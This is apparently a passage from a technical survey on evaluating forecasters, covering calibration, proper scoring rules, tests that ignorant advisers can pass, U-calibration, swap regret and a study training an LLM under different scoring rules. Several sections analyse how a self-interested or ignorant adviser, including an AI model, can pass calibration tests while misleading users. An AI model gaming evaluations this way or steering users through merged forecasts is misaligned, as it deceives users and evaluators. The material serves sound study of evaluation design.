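The constant adviser is perfectly calibrated but provides no information except that it rains half the time. The extreme adviser is the only one with a calibration error, yet it has a better Brier score than two of the advisers without one. A user who learned to read its "100 per cent" as 80 per cent and its "0 per cent" as 20 per cent would have all the information that the truthful adviser has.

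Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, describe forecasting as sorting days into bins and labelling each bin. The Brier score is the sum of a labelling error, which is the calibration error with the gaps squared, and a sorting error, which is the variance of the outcomes within the bins. The extreme adviser has a labelling error of 0.04 and a sorting error of 0.16, while the constant adviser has 0 and 0.25. Foster and Hart prove that anyone can fix the labels as the forecasts arrive, without knowing anything about the weather, by replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on the earlier days when the adviser said the same thing. In the long run this removes the labelling error from the Brier score, whatever the weather. Expertise shows in the sorting, so they advise testing experts by the Brier score and not by calibration alone.

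Calibration still has practical value. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives the example of a traveller who hears a rain forecast in an unfamiliar city. If the local forecaster is calibrated, a timid traveller can carry an umbrella whenever the forecast exceeds 20 per cent and a hardy one can wait for 99 per cent, and neither needs to study the forecaster's record. The paper also describes a large online retailer whose purchasing team had learned to buy more than its badly calibrated forecasting model suggested. When the retailer installed a more accurate and well-calibrated model, it lost money until the team stopped buying extra.

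All users can agree on whether an adviser is calibrated, but they may disagree about which of two calibrated advisers is better. Each decision problem has its own proper scoring rule, which is the loss a user suffers by acting on the forecast. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, show that an adviser whose calibration error goes to zero under the Brier score also does so under every bounded proper rule. Comparisons of how well advisers sort cases, however, can depend on the rule. Foster and Hart construct two perfectly calibrated series of forecasts in which the first does at least as well as the second under the Brier score but worse under the spherical score, which is also proper. An evaluator who ranks calibrated advisers by how informative they are may therefore favour some users over others, although every user would do at least as well with the truthful adviser in the table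 as with the constant one.

### Calibration without knowledge

The evaluator can easily expose the constant adviser by looking only at days that follow rain, when it rains about 80 per cent of the time but the adviser still says 50. Dawid studied checks of this kind, in which the evaluator picks the test days by any rule that uses only information available before the outcome. A coherent forecaster is one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability and who updates them as evidence arrives. Dawid proved that such a forecaster must be certain that it will pass every check of this kind in the long run. He found this awkward because real forecasters are often miscalibrated, yet a coherent forecaster has to dismiss all evidence of its own miscalibration.

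Dawid's theorem concerns what forecasters believe about themselves. A separate result, from Oakes (1985), shows that an adviser with no idea how the weather works cannot guarantee calibration by following a fixed rule, because for any such rule there is some weather process on which it is miscalibrated. In an extreme case, it rains exactly when the adviser puts the chance of rain below 50 per cent. Every forecast is then at least 0.5 away from the frequency of rain on the days it was given, so the calibration error is at least 0.5.

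Foster and Vohra (1998) showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* that an adviser who randomises can be calibrated on any sequence of outcomes. Each day's outcome may depend on everything that happened up to the day before, but not on the adviser's random draw for that day. Hart recalls that several journals rejected the paper on the grounds that the result "cannot be true", and that it was published seven years after the technical report.

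Foster and Hart explain how this can work through what they call forecast hedging, which makes today's error tend to offset earlier ones. Suppose it has rained on two more of the "50 per cent" days than the label implied, and on two fewer of the "60 per cent" days. The adviser tosses a fair coin to choose between the two labels today. If it rains, the surplus at 50 grows by 0.5 of a day or the shortfall at 60 shrinks by 0.4, depending on the coin. If it stays dry, the surplus shrinks by 0.5 or the shortfall grows by 0.6. Averaged over the coin toss, the total gap (surplus plus shortfall) grows by 0.05 of a day whether or not it rains. The calibration error is the total gap divided by the number of days, so growth of 0.05 a day holds the error to roughly 0.05, and more closely spaced labels would hold it lower. The adviser can always find somewhere to hedge, because there can be no shortfall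 at 0 per cent and no surplus at 100 per cent, so surpluses must give way to shortfalls somewhere between them.

Foster and Hart suggest calling this procedure "backcasting", since it only repairs the past record and does not predict the weather. They add that because calibration is so easy to obtain, it is unsurprising that election forecasters and superforecasters are often calibrated, though they do not suppose that these forecasters hedge on purpose.

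### Why stricter tests do not help

An evaluator might respond with more checks, such as Dawid's selected days. Several researchers showed that an ignorant adviser can pass many of these extended tests too, and Sandroni proved a general result in 2003. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) gives an extended version of his proof.

The evaluator collects forecasts and outcomes for a fixed number of days and then passes or fails the adviser. The evaluator does not know what process generates the weather, so a fair test must give an adviser who reports the true probabilities a high chance of passing, say at least 0.95, whatever that process is.

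1. Imagine a game in which the adviser picks a theory, which determines its forecasts, and an opponent picks the process that generates the weather. The adviser's payoff is its probability of passing. Both may pick at random.
2. If the adviser knew the opponent's choice, it could announce that process as its theory and pass with probability at least 0.95. This holds even if the opponent picks at random among several processes, because the resulting mixture is also a process that the adviser could announce.
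3. By the minimax theorem, which von Neumann proved in 1928 and Fan later extended, the adviser does not need to know the opponent's choice. If it has a reply worth 0.95 to every choice, then it also has a single randomised strategy worth 0.95, or as close to that as it likes, against all of them.
4. That strategy depends only on the test. An adviser who has read the rules of the test can in principle work it out without knowing anything about the weather.

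Hart points out that the reasoning in the third step is normally a fallacy, since every child has a mother but no woman is the mother of every child. It is valid here because the players can randomise and the game is, roughly speaking, finite. Making the test harsher does not defeat the argument. If an expert who reports the true probabilities is guaranteed only an 80 per cent chance of passing, an ignorant adviser can still guarantee about the same chance.

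The theorem shows that a cheating strategy exists but doesn't always provide one. For calibration, Hart's version of the argument shows that an adviser who knows nothing can use N evenly spaced labels to keep its expected calibration error down to 1/N after N³ days. That is 1,000 days for an error of 0.1 and 8,000 for an error of 0.05.

*A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) describes how a test that can be passed without knowledge undermines a contract for hiring an adviser. Suppose the evaluator pays an adviser 1 for its theory and fines it 10 if the theory fails a test that the truth passes with probability 0.95. An expert expects at least 1 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 and accepts. If an ignorant adviser can secure nearly 0.5 by randomising its choice of theory, it accepts too, and the evaluator can't tell from acceptance whether the adviser is an expert.

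A pass mark on the Brier score would not avoid this problem. Even an expert scores 0.25 on coin tosses, so a mark that experts can meet in every possible world cannot be stricter than 0.25. An adviser who always says 50 per cent will meet that mark.

### Escapes from the theorem

Sandroni's result assumes that there is one adviser, that the record is finite, and that the evaluator has not ruled out any possible process. It also assumes that the test uses only the forecasts the adviser actually made. Researchers have found tests that work when some of these assumptions are dropped.

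Sandroni and Shmaya drop two of them together. They suppose that the evaluator knows the process to be exchangeable, which means that the order of the outcomes carries no information, as with repeated tosses of a coin whose bias is unknown. If the record is finite, the four steps still go through despite this knowledge. Shmaya had proved in 2008 that an infinite record does not help by itself either. With both, Sandroni and Shmaya can build a test that an expert passes with probability one and that no ignorant adviser can be confident of passing. The test compares the coin's exact bias, which the infinite record reveals, with the biases the adviser thought likely at the start, which can be inferred from its forecasts along the way.

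The test requires an infinite record, which no evaluator has. Sandroni and Shmaya also point out that an ignorant adviser who begins by treating every bias as equally likely will give forecasts that come ever closer to an expert's as the tosses accumulate, even though an evaluator can use the test to tell the two apart. When the evaluator rules out no process, an ignorant adviser cannot learn to forecast like an expert but can pass the same tests. So whether an adviser had knowledge at the outset can be quite a different question from whether its forecasts are good, and an evaluator with a decision to make usually cares more about the forecasts.

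Olszewski and Sandroni drop the assumption about the forecasts. Their adviser must hand over a complete theory, with a forecast for every possible history, including those that never occur. The evaluator keeps a fixed list of outcome sequences, chosen so that every finite run of outcomes is the start of one of them. Around each listed sequence it marks off a neighbourhood, which contains every sequence that matches the listed one up to some point. It makes the neighbourhoods so small that, under the adviser's own theory, the outcomes will almost certainly either avoid them all or follow a listed sequence exactly. It then repeats this with smaller and smaller neighbourhoods. The theory fails if the actual sequence of outcomes is not on the list but falls inside some neighbourhood every time. A true theory has probability zero of failing. But for any random mixture of theories, some sequences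 make the adviser fail for certain, because a small enough neighbourhood of a listed sequence lies inside the ones the evaluator would draw for nearly every theory in the mixture.

This disproves the idea that an ignorant adviser can pass every conceivable test, but it has little practical use as a test. Olszewski and Sandroni do not claim that an ignorant adviser will probably fail it, or that a theory that passes is close to the truth. For any finite list of processes, the adviser can make failure very unlikely under any of them. A human forecaster also could not write down a theory covering every history. An evaluator could at least run an AI model on many invented histories, though never on all of them. Olszewski and Sandroni also mention a test by Fortnow and Vohra that an adviser can beat in principle, but only with a great deal of computation, which is less reassuring when the adviser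 is a powerful computer system.

The third escape is to bring in a second adviser. Barreras and Riascos (2016), in *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, propose paying each adviser the amount by which its Brier score beats its rival's, plus a small bonus b. If the true probability is p, the adviser says y and the rival says r, the adviser's expected payment is

(r − p)² − (y − p)² + b.

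The difficulty of the question doesn't affect the payment, because both advisers face the same question. An expert who reports the true probability p receives at least the bonus b on average. An ignorant adviser who thinks p could be 0.2 or 0.8 is safest reporting 0.5, but against a rival who knows the truth, this loses 0.3² = 0.09 on average. With a bonus of 0.05, the adviser still expects to lose 0.04 in the worst case, so a sufficiently cautious one will decline the contract, even if it covers only one question.

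The contract that Barreras and Riascos present as settling the debate depends heavily on that caution. An ignorant adviser who doubts that its rival knows any better may well take the chance. Two ignorant advisers who give identical answers are each certain to collect the bonus, which is a serious weakness if they are copies of one AI model or learned from much the same data. Earlier research on comparing advisers is mixed. By Barreras and Riascos's account, Al-Najjar and Weinstein found a test that picks out the expert with high probability if one of the two is an expert, while Olszewski and Sandroni showed that two ignorant advisers can each pass a comparative test without coordinating, even with unlimited data. Comparison is most useful when the evaluator has independent grounds for trusting at least one of the advisers.

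### Calibration without candour

An adviser who knows the true probabilities can also abuse a calibration test. Jain and Perchet study an adviser who has a stake in what the user does. Each day the adviser gives a forecast, the user acts, and both see the outcome. As long as the record looks calibrated, the user does whatever would be best if the forecast were true. If the record fails the test, the user stops listening, which leaves the adviser worse off.

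Suppose that the risk of a harmful event is 0.8 on half of all days and 0.2 on the other half. The user takes precautions when the forecast is 0.5 or higher, and the adviser, who perhaps sells the precautions, wants the user to take them every day. An honest adviser forecasts 0.8 or 0.2, and the user acts on half the days. If the adviser forecasts 0.5 every day instead, the user acts every day. The event happens on half of the days, so the adviser's calibration error is still zero, but the user makes the right choice on only 50 per cent of days, down from 80 per cent with the honest forecasts.

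The test limits how much the adviser can distort its forecasts. If only a quarter of the days carried a risk of 0.8 and the rest carried 0.2, the average risk would be 0.35, and saying 0.5 every day would be miscalibrated. The adviser could still say 0.5 on all the high-risk days and a third of the low-risk days, and 0.2 on the rest. The average risk on the "0.5" days would then be 0.5, and the user would act on half of the days instead of a quarter. Jain and Perchet prove that, for processes with stable long-run statistics, calibration permits only this kind of merging. The adviser can give days with different risks the same forecast if it equals their average risk, so it cannot make its forecasts more extreme than the true risks.

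They also prove that the adviser's best long-run payoff is the same as in "Bayesian persuasion", a problem economists had already solved, in which a sender publicly commits in advance to a rule for what it will say. Without such a commitment, a sender would normally do worse, because the listener would suspect a lie. Here the calibration test, though meant to protect the user, gives a self-interested adviser the credibility that the commitment would have provided.

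Merging can produce individual forecasts that are far from the true chance. In another of their examples, a financial platform knows each day that the chance of a good market is either 5 or 95 per cent. Precise forecasts improve its reputation, but vague ones keep users on the site longer as they look for more information. With certain weights on these two aims, the platform does best by announcing 15 and 85 per cent. To keep these forecasts calibrated, it announces 85 per cent on one in nine of the days when the true chance is 5 per cent.

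The user cannot detect the loss from the forecasts and outcomes alone. On days when the adviser says 0.5, acting and not acting are equally good on average, so no other way of responding to the forecasts would have done better. Foster and Hart prove in *Proper Calibeating* that calibration guarantees this for users with any bounded utility function, but the guarantee covers only the information that the adviser chose to pass on.

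A user with some information of their own may notice more. If high-risk days tend to follow one another, as in the rain example, the user can apply Dawid's method by looking only at the days after a harmful event. An honest adviser would expect to pass this check, but one who says 0.5 every day would fail because the event happens on more than half of those days. The check can use only facts that the user already has and thinks to try, so it does little against an adviser whose advantage is knowing things the user has never seen.

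A proper scoring rule penalises the merging directly. The honest adviser's Brier score is 0.16, and saying 0.5 every day raises it to 0.25. Suppose the adviser gains s whenever the user acts, and the evaluator deducts k times its Brier score. Saying 0.5 every day then adds 0.5s to the adviser's daily gain and 0.09k to the daily deduction, so the score deters the adviser only if k is more than about 5.6 times s. Without a calibration test, the adviser could instead say 0.8 honestly on high-risk days and 0.5 on low-risk days. This adds the same 0.5s to the gain but only 0.045k to the deduction, so deterring it requires k to be more than 11 times s. A calibration test would expose this second strategy, since the event happens on only 20 per cent of the "0.5" days, so using the test together with the score halves the k the evaluator needs.

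To set k, the evaluator needs an upper limit on the adviser's stake but does not have to state its own preferences. For a human adviser, that limit might come from a disclosure of financial interests. For a trained model, the evaluator would need to know how strongly training rewarded outputs that led users to act, which even the developer may not know.

A user who gives up the calibration test and learns from experience instead can end up worse off. Jain and Perchet consider a user who treats each forecast as a signal and takes the action that has worked best so far after that signal. Many standard learning algorithms behave like this. In their example, the adviser uses two signals, "low" and "high", honestly for the first half of the period and then swaps them. The user's long experience with the honest signals outweighs the new evidence for some time, and even after the user starts to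 adjust, the choices are still wrong for the day's actual risk. The adviser averages about 2.55 per day, compared with a maximum of 2 under the calibration test. If the signals had been stated as probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, a calibration test would have exposed the swap, because by the end the event would have followed each forecast half of the time.

All of these schemes require the adviser to know how the user will respond. In the example with risks of 0.8 and 0.2, a user who acts only at 0.6 or above would ignore a daily forecast of 0.5, and the adviser would get less action than from honest forecasts. If the adviser knew that the threshold was 0.6, it could merge only one low-risk day with every two high-risk days, and the user would act on 75 per cent of days. An evaluator that keeps its threshold private therefore has some protection against a calibrated adviser with an agenda, at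 least until the adviser has seen enough of its decisions to infer the threshold.

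## Forecasts for a user whose aims are unknown

An adviser that does not know a user's threshold also does not know which distinctions the user needs. A doctor who treats every patient with a risk above 5 per cent needs to know whether a risk is 2 or 18 per cent, but can ignore the difference between 40 and 60. A surgeon who operates only above 55 per cent has the opposite needs. Any proper scoring rule used to judge the adviser for both of them has weights for different users built into it. This follows from the connection that Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, made between proper scoring rules and simple choices between two actions.

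### The users behind a scoring rule

Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, explains the result with the example of Alice, who is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Her utility is −1 if she carries it and it rains, −2 if she carries it and it stays dry, −4 if she leaves it at home and gets soaked, and 0 if she leaves it at home on a dry day. If the chance of rain is p, carrying it has an expected utility of p − 2 and leaving it has −4p, so she should carry it when p is above 0.4. A forecast can affect her only through whether it is above or below 0.4. Compared with the best choice for the day's weather, carrying the umbrella on a dry day lowers her utility by 2 and getting soaked lowers it by 3. Dividing each loss by their sum gives 0.4 and 0.6.

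Any choice between acting and waiting can take this form. For a user with threshold q, the loss is q from acting needlessly and 1 − q from failing to act when the event happens, both multiplied by the stakes. The threshold is the ratio c₁ / (c₁ + c₂) from the dispute between Rudner and Jeffrey.

Now imagine many users who hear the same forecast but have different thresholds, and let m(q) be the weight on users with threshold q. If the adviser reports y and the event happens, everyone with a threshold above y has wrongly waited. If it does not happen, everyone with a threshold below y has acted for nothing. Their combined losses are

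∫ (1 − q) m(q) dq, from y to 1, if the event happens, and

∫ q m(q) dq, from 0 to y, if it does not.

This total is always a proper scoring rule and, with some technical exceptions, every proper scoring rule is such a total. Setting m(q) = 2 gives (1 − y)² and y², which is the Brier score. Setting m(q) = 1/(q(1 − q)) gives the log score, which therefore puts about 25 times as much weight on a user with a threshold of 0.01 as on one with a threshold of 0.5. The spherical score puts nearly three times as much weight on thresholds near 0.5 as on those near 0 or 1.

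Levinstein interprets the weight as the chance of facing a decision with that threshold, multiplied by what is at stake in it. For instance, someone buying fire insurance cares a lot whether the risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, so a rule like the log score suits them better. Even that rule isn't ideal, because it distinguishes between risks of 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million, and the buyer would do the same thing in both cases.

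The weights can change which of two advisers scores better. Suppose a hospital has four equally large groups of patients, whose true risks of a complication are 0.02, 0.18, 0.4 and 0.6. Adviser X cannot tell the two high-risk groups apart and reports 0.02, 0.18, 0.5 and 0.5. Adviser Y cannot tell the two low-risk groups apart and reports 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6. Both are perfectly calibrated. When a user with threshold q makes the wrong choice for a group with risk p, the loss per patient is the difference between q and p. The table gives the loss averaged over all patients.

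| User's threshold | Loss from X's errors | Loss from Y's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.0075 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0.0075 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.0125 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.0125 | 0 |

The user who acts at a threshold of 0.05 needs X, and the one who acts at 0.55 needs Y. Y has the better average Brier score, at 0.1650 against 0.1668, but X has the better log score, at −0.489 against −0.499. X's errors harm users with thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6, while Y's harm users with thresholds between 0.02 and 0.18. Y does better on the Brier score because that score counts all thresholds equally, and X's errors are larger and cover a wider range. The log score gives a threshold of 0.1 almost three times the weight of 0.5, which reverses the ranking. An evaluator who picks one of these scores is therefore judging whose decisions matter more, perhaps without noticing.

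A scoring rule's weights can also determine which of two real forecasting systems it ranks higher. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) finds this for two systems that predict solar flares, MCSTAT and ASSA, and *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) finds it for an official weather forecast and an automated one. Measures that aren't scoring rules can contain weights too. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures how well forecasts rank the cases where the event happened above the others. According to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), the statistician David Hand showed that, for a calibrated classifier, AUC amounts to averaging over users with a particular and undesirable set of weights.

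An evaluator can avoid choosing weights by drawing a Murphy diagram, which plots each adviser's average loss at every threshold. Users can then compare the advisers at their own thresholds. When the curves cross, as they do for X and Y, neither adviser is better at every threshold.

### One model trained under five rules

Developers also use scoring rules to train advisers, and the choice of rule could change the advisers' forecasts. In theory, the choice among strictly proper rules should make no difference. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* by training the same language model, GPT-OSS-120B, under five different rules.

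The researchers used 7,076 training questions about news events 7 to 90 days ahead, and showed the model only news from before each question's cutoff date. The model made eight forecasts per question. Training then made forecasts that scored above the average of the eight more likely, and the others less likely. Three of the scoring rules were the log, Brier and spherical scores. The other two were Beta(2,8), which puts the most weight on a threshold of 0.125, and Beta(8,8), which puts the most on 0.5. The researchers kept the training data, number of steps and other settings the same throughout.

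They then tested each version on 965 new questions, with five forecasts per question. The calibration error in the table is calculated by grouping the forecasts into ten bins.

| Training rule | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.513 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.519 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.527 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.522 | 0.045 |
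| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.554 | 0.095 |
| None (original model) | 0.1861 | −0.559 | 0.110 |

All five versions improved on the original. The events happened in 28.5 per cent of the test questions, so a forecaster who gave that figure every time would have had a Brier score of about 0.204. The differences among the four best versions are small by comparison, and Brier training lost its narrow lead when Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier training three times each. In those runs, the log-trained models had the better average Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662) and the lower average calibration error (0.043 against 0.066), although the worst log run was less well calibrated than the best Brier run.

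Training on a rule did not reliably produce the best model for that rule. The version trained on Beta(8,8) came last of the five even when the researchers scored it with Beta(8,8). An evaluator whose users all have thresholds near 0.5 has good reason to test advisers with Beta(8,8), but no reason from these results to train them on it.

Across the repeated runs, Brier and log training differed more consistently in the kinds of error they produced. The researchers estimate that forecasts from Brier training contained more information about the outcomes, while those from log training had less bias and less random noise. Noise matters more to a user who acts on a single forecast, because averaging many forecasts can remove much of it. These results come from one model and one set of questions, and the researchers trained only once under each of the other three rules. Answer length also varied,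 from about 360 tokens (pieces of text) for the spherical version to about 2,700 for Beta(8,8), so the versions did not use equal amounts of computation.

### Advisers that every user prefers

Some advisers are at least as good as others for every user. An adviser Z who reported all four true risks at the hospital would serve any user at least as well as X, because the user could turn Z's forecasts into X's by replacing 0.4 and 0.6 with 0.5. The statistician David Blackwell generalized this idea by ranking one source of information above another if a user could reproduce the second from the first by merging signals or adding random noise, without looking at the outcome. He proved that this is possible exactly when every user, whatever their utility function, can do at least as well with the first source.

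An evaluator with no stated preferences would like this, but it leaves most pairs of advisers unranked. DeGroot (1987), in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, points out that even among well-calibrated experts the ordering is only partial. To rank above another, a calibrated adviser must have losses no higher at any threshold, the same condition that *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) gives for one forecast to dominate another under every scoring rule of the relevant kind. An adviser who is far better at nearly every threshold but slightly worse between 0.93 and 0.94 fails this condition. So do any two advisers with different blind spots, such as X and Y. More data would not help rank X and Y, because the evaluator already knows everything about them.

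Blackwell's ordering also assumes that users know how to interpret the forecasts. It ranks the extreme adviser in the earlier rain example equal to the truthful one because a user could translate one set of forecasts into the other. A user who takes the forecasts at face value needs a different kind of guarantee.

### U-calibration

Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, ask whether every user can safely act on the forecasts as they stand. They compare each user's results with what the user would have got by assuming the base rate, β, every day. The base rate is the share of all T days on which the event happened, which nobody knows until the end. A user's regret is how much worse they did by following the adviser. The U-calibration error is the regret of the worst-off user,

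UCal = max over ℓ of Σ [ℓ(yₜ, xₜ) − ℓ(β, xₜ)],

where the sum runs over the T days, yₜ is the forecast, xₜ is the outcome, and ℓ can be any proper scoring rule, written as a penalty, with values between −1 and 1. Taking the maximum over scoring rules covers all users because each user's losses form a proper scoring rule. An adviser is U-calibrated if this error, divided by T, goes to zero.

A good score under one rule does not guarantee this. The extreme adviser has a Brier score of 0.20, which is better than the 0.25 from always forecasting the base rate of 50 per cent. But a user with a threshold of 0.1 loses 0.9 when caught out by rain and 0.1 when they prepare and it stays dry. Preparing every day is best for this user, with an average loss of 0.05. Following the extreme adviser raises the loss to 0.10, because it rains on a fifth of the "0 per cent" days. Kleinberg and colleagues prove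 that under every bounded proper rule, an adviser can match the base rate's score and still leave some other user clearly worse off.

Ordinary calibration protects every user, because if utilities lie between −1 and 1, no user's average regret can exceed four times the calibration error. But calibration is a stricter requirement than users need. Suppose it rains for 100 days and then stays dry for 100, and an adviser forecasts a 100 per cent chance of rain on the first day and afterwards reports the share of rainy days so far. During the dry half its forecasts fall from 100 per cent to about 50 although it never rains, so its calibration error is about 0.35. A user who prepares when the forecast is at least 0.8 does so on all 100 rainy days and the first 25 dry ones, and loses 25 × 0.8 = 20. If the user had assumed 50 per cent throughout, they would never have prepared and would also have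 lost 20 (100 × 0.2). Kleinberg and colleagues show that as the two spells get longer, every user does as well with the adviser's forecasts as with the base rate.

U-calibration is a weaker requirement than ordinary calibration, so an adviser can achieve it faster. The paper gives a method whose expected total error grows only with the square root of T, even if an opponent picks the weather in advance. For ordinary calibration, the total error of any method grows at least as fast as T to the power 0.528, and with the best methods Kleinberg and colleagues knew of, it grows as T to the power two thirds. Over 10,000 days, ignoring constants, those methods would average an error of about 0.046 a day, compared with 0.01 for U-calibration.

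Each day the adviser reports roughly the share of rainy days so far, plus random noise that shrinks as the record grows. Because of this noise, a user with any threshold acts with the same probabilities as if they were running Hedge, a standard learning algorithm, on their own decision problem. The adviser needs to know only how often it has rained. U-calibration therefore shows that following the adviser is safe compared with assuming the base rate, but it is no evidence of expertise.

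With more than two outcomes, checking calibration for each one separately is not enough. Kleinberg and colleagues construct an adviser who forecasts three outcomes, such as dry weather, rain and snow, and is perfectly calibrated for each. But on one day in nine the adviser forecasts a two-thirds chance of dry weather and a one-third chance of rain, and it rains on all of those days. On the other days given a two-thirds chance of dry weather, it is dry more often than forecast, so the record for dry weather balances out. The records for rain and snow balance out in the same way. A user who takes a risk on dry weather only when they hear that combination loses every time.

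For yes-or-no events, an evaluator can estimate the worst-off user's regret to within a factor of two by checking each threshold. No equally simple list of checks is known for events with more than two outcomes, and with four or more, Kleinberg and colleagues prove that no family of rules described smoothly by a fixed number of parameters can generate all the others. They can still compute the error efficiently, and they give a forecasting method for any number of outcomes. The method's guarantee is slightly weaker because it limits the expected regret of each user chosen in advance, not of whichever user turns out to have fared worst.

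### Swap regret

In the example with 100 rainy days, a user might stay at home when the forecast is above 80 per cent, carry an umbrella when it is between 30 and 80, and go out without one when it is lower. This user carries an umbrella on the last 75 days, and it rains on none of them. They do no worse than someone who assumes 50 per cent and carries an umbrella on all 200 days, but they could fairly complain that they should have left the umbrella behind every time they took it.

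Swap regret measures complaints of this kind. Roth and Shi (2024), in *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents*, define it as the most a user could have gained by replacing each action, every time they took it, with another action chosen for that case. Unlike U-calibration, ordinary calibration guarantees low swap regret. Kleinberg and colleagues think this difference matters most when someone with a stake in the user's choice controls the outcome, as in a game, because such an opponent can manipulate users who have only the guarantee from U-calibration. They see no obvious need for the stronger guarantee in weather forecasting.

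Kleinberg and colleagues also concluded that calibration is essentially necessary for low swap regret, since any miscalibrated record gives some user swap regret. Roth and Shi nevertheless achieved low swap regret for all users faster than any method can achieve calibration. Both results are correct, because the regret in the earlier proof is at least the calibration error with the gaps between forecasts and observed frequencies squared. Squaring makes small gaps much smaller, so swap regret can shrink faster than calibration error.

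Roth and Shi's method relies on a user taking the same action over a range of forecasts. Someone who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast is between 30 and 80 per cent is unharmed if it rains too often after "40 per cent" and too rarely after "60 per cent", as long as the errors cancel. Roth and Shi therefore require the average forecast to match the frequency of rain over every range, instead of at every number. For yes-or-no events, total swap regret then grows roughly as the square root of T, which is the best possible rate. By June 2026, *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret* (2026) had extended the same dependence on T to three outcomes with an efficient algorithm, and to more outcomes with an inefficient one.

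### What the guarantees take for granted

The benchmark for U-calibration is easy to meet. The constant adviser from the rain example meets it, although a user who remembers yesterday's weather could do much better. The seller of precautions who merged high-risk and low-risk days also meets it. Any merging that passes a calibration test also passes the weaker U-calibration test. Measuring swap regret doesn't reveal the merging either, because calibration keeps swap regret low.

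Some users could also do better than the guarantee without the forecasts. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (2026) notes that regret can grow more slowly than the square root of T in some decision problems. A user with such a problem may prefer to ignore the forecasts and run their own learning algorithm.

Researchers have since worked with richer benchmarks and with users who face constraints. *Online Omniprediction with Long-Term Constraints* (2025) gives guarantees for such users, but it starts from a list of possible users, each with a utility function and constraints, so it still needs some information about preferences. The list can be long, because in the framework that Roth and Shi use, regret depends on its length only through the logarithm. Going from a thousand candidates to a million raises that part of the regret bound by a factor of about 1.4.

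All of these guarantees also assume that users respond to a forecast in the best way for their own aims, or close to it. Roth and Shi show that a small difference in the response can matter a great deal. Suppose an adviser alternates between 49 and 51 per cent, and it always rains after "49" and never after "51". A user who prepares at 49 per cent or more prepares every day and is right half the time, which matches the average forecast. A user who prepares at 50 per cent or more is wrong every day, though the two have almost the same utility function. Roth and Shi's method for many outcomes avoids such jumps by assuming that users respond smoothly, so that a slightly higher forecast makes them only slightly more likely to act. It also needs an upper limit on how many actions each user has. According to *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights* (2026), if users may respond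 in any way, only full calibration keeps the forecast errors under control.

Finally, the guarantees cover only users whose utility depends on the outcomes in the forecast. Guarantees for forecasts of whether a project will finish on time do not extend to a user who also cares about injuries. As the example with dry weather, rain and snow shows, adding a separate forecast for injuries would not be enough, because the user may need the probability of each combination of delay and injury outcomes. Ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 combinations, and the guarantees weaken as the number of outcomes grows. Levinstein adds the condition that neither the user's action nor the belief itself affects the event, which rules out much of the advice people seek about their own plans.

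### When accurate advice leads to worse decisions

Users often have other ways to learn about a case, and advice can change how much they use those sources. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models a user who hears from an AI system, decides how much further investigation to pay for, and then acts. In the model, the AI is accurate and the user interprets its advice correctly.

In the main example, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient. There is a 10 per cent chance that the patient is severely ill, in which case treatment is worth 3. There is a 30 per cent chance that the condition is mild and treatment is worth 1, and a 60 per cent chance that treatment would be harmful and is worth −3. Not treating the patient is always worth 0. The doctor can order tests, and tests that reduce uncertainty more cost more.

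Without the AI, the doctor tests before deciding. The treatment decisions are worth 0.364 on average, and the tests cost 0.244. With the AI, every severe case is identified without error, and the doctor treats those patients, which is worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.300. For everyone else, treatment is now twice as likely to be harmful as helpful, and the chance of finding a mild case no longer justifies the cost of testing, so the doctor stops testing and treats none of them. The average value of the treatment decisions falls by about 18 per cent, from 0.364 to 0.300.

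The AI's forecasts would pass a U-calibration test here. Following the AI looks like an improvement because a doctor who relied on the base rates without testing would have treated nobody and gained 0. The loss appears only when we compare following the AI with ordering the tests that the doctor would otherwise have ordered.

Whether this counts as harm depends on how the evaluator weighs the doctor's effort against the patients' health, a value judgment that the evaluator cannot settle from any record of the AI's accuracy. Once the cost of testing is subtracted, the doctor's own result improves from 0.120 to 0.300, but some patients with the mild condition miss a treatment that would have helped them. Chen and colleagues also give an example with a different cost of information, in which advice lowers the result both before and after subtracting that cost.

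They prove that accurate advice can reduce the quality of decisions in this way only when there are three or more possible states, rather than two such as ill and healthy. In those cases, making the advice more informative may at first make decisions worse. In the treatment example, an AI that identified every patient's condition would raise the value of the decisions to 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, but the value can first fall to 0.300 as the advice improves from none to perfect. These results apply to a model of a rational doctor, and experiments are needed to find out how often real doctors respond like this. Chen and colleagues recommend that anyone auditing an AI adviser record the follow-up tests and checks that its users carry out, as well as their final decisions.

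## Consistency checks when the true answer is unavailable

Scoring rules, calibration tests and U-calibration all compare forecasts with outcomes, so an evaluator can't use them to judge a forecast about 2050 until 2050. An evaluator who can't wait can ask the adviser several related questions and check whether the answers are consistent. Suppose an adviser gives a bridge a 70 per cent chance of lasting fifty years and a 60 per cent chance of lasting forty. At least one number is wrong, because a bridge that lasts fifty years has also lasted forty. The evaluator can see this without knowing anything about bridges or saying whether they want this one to last.

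### The Dutch book argument

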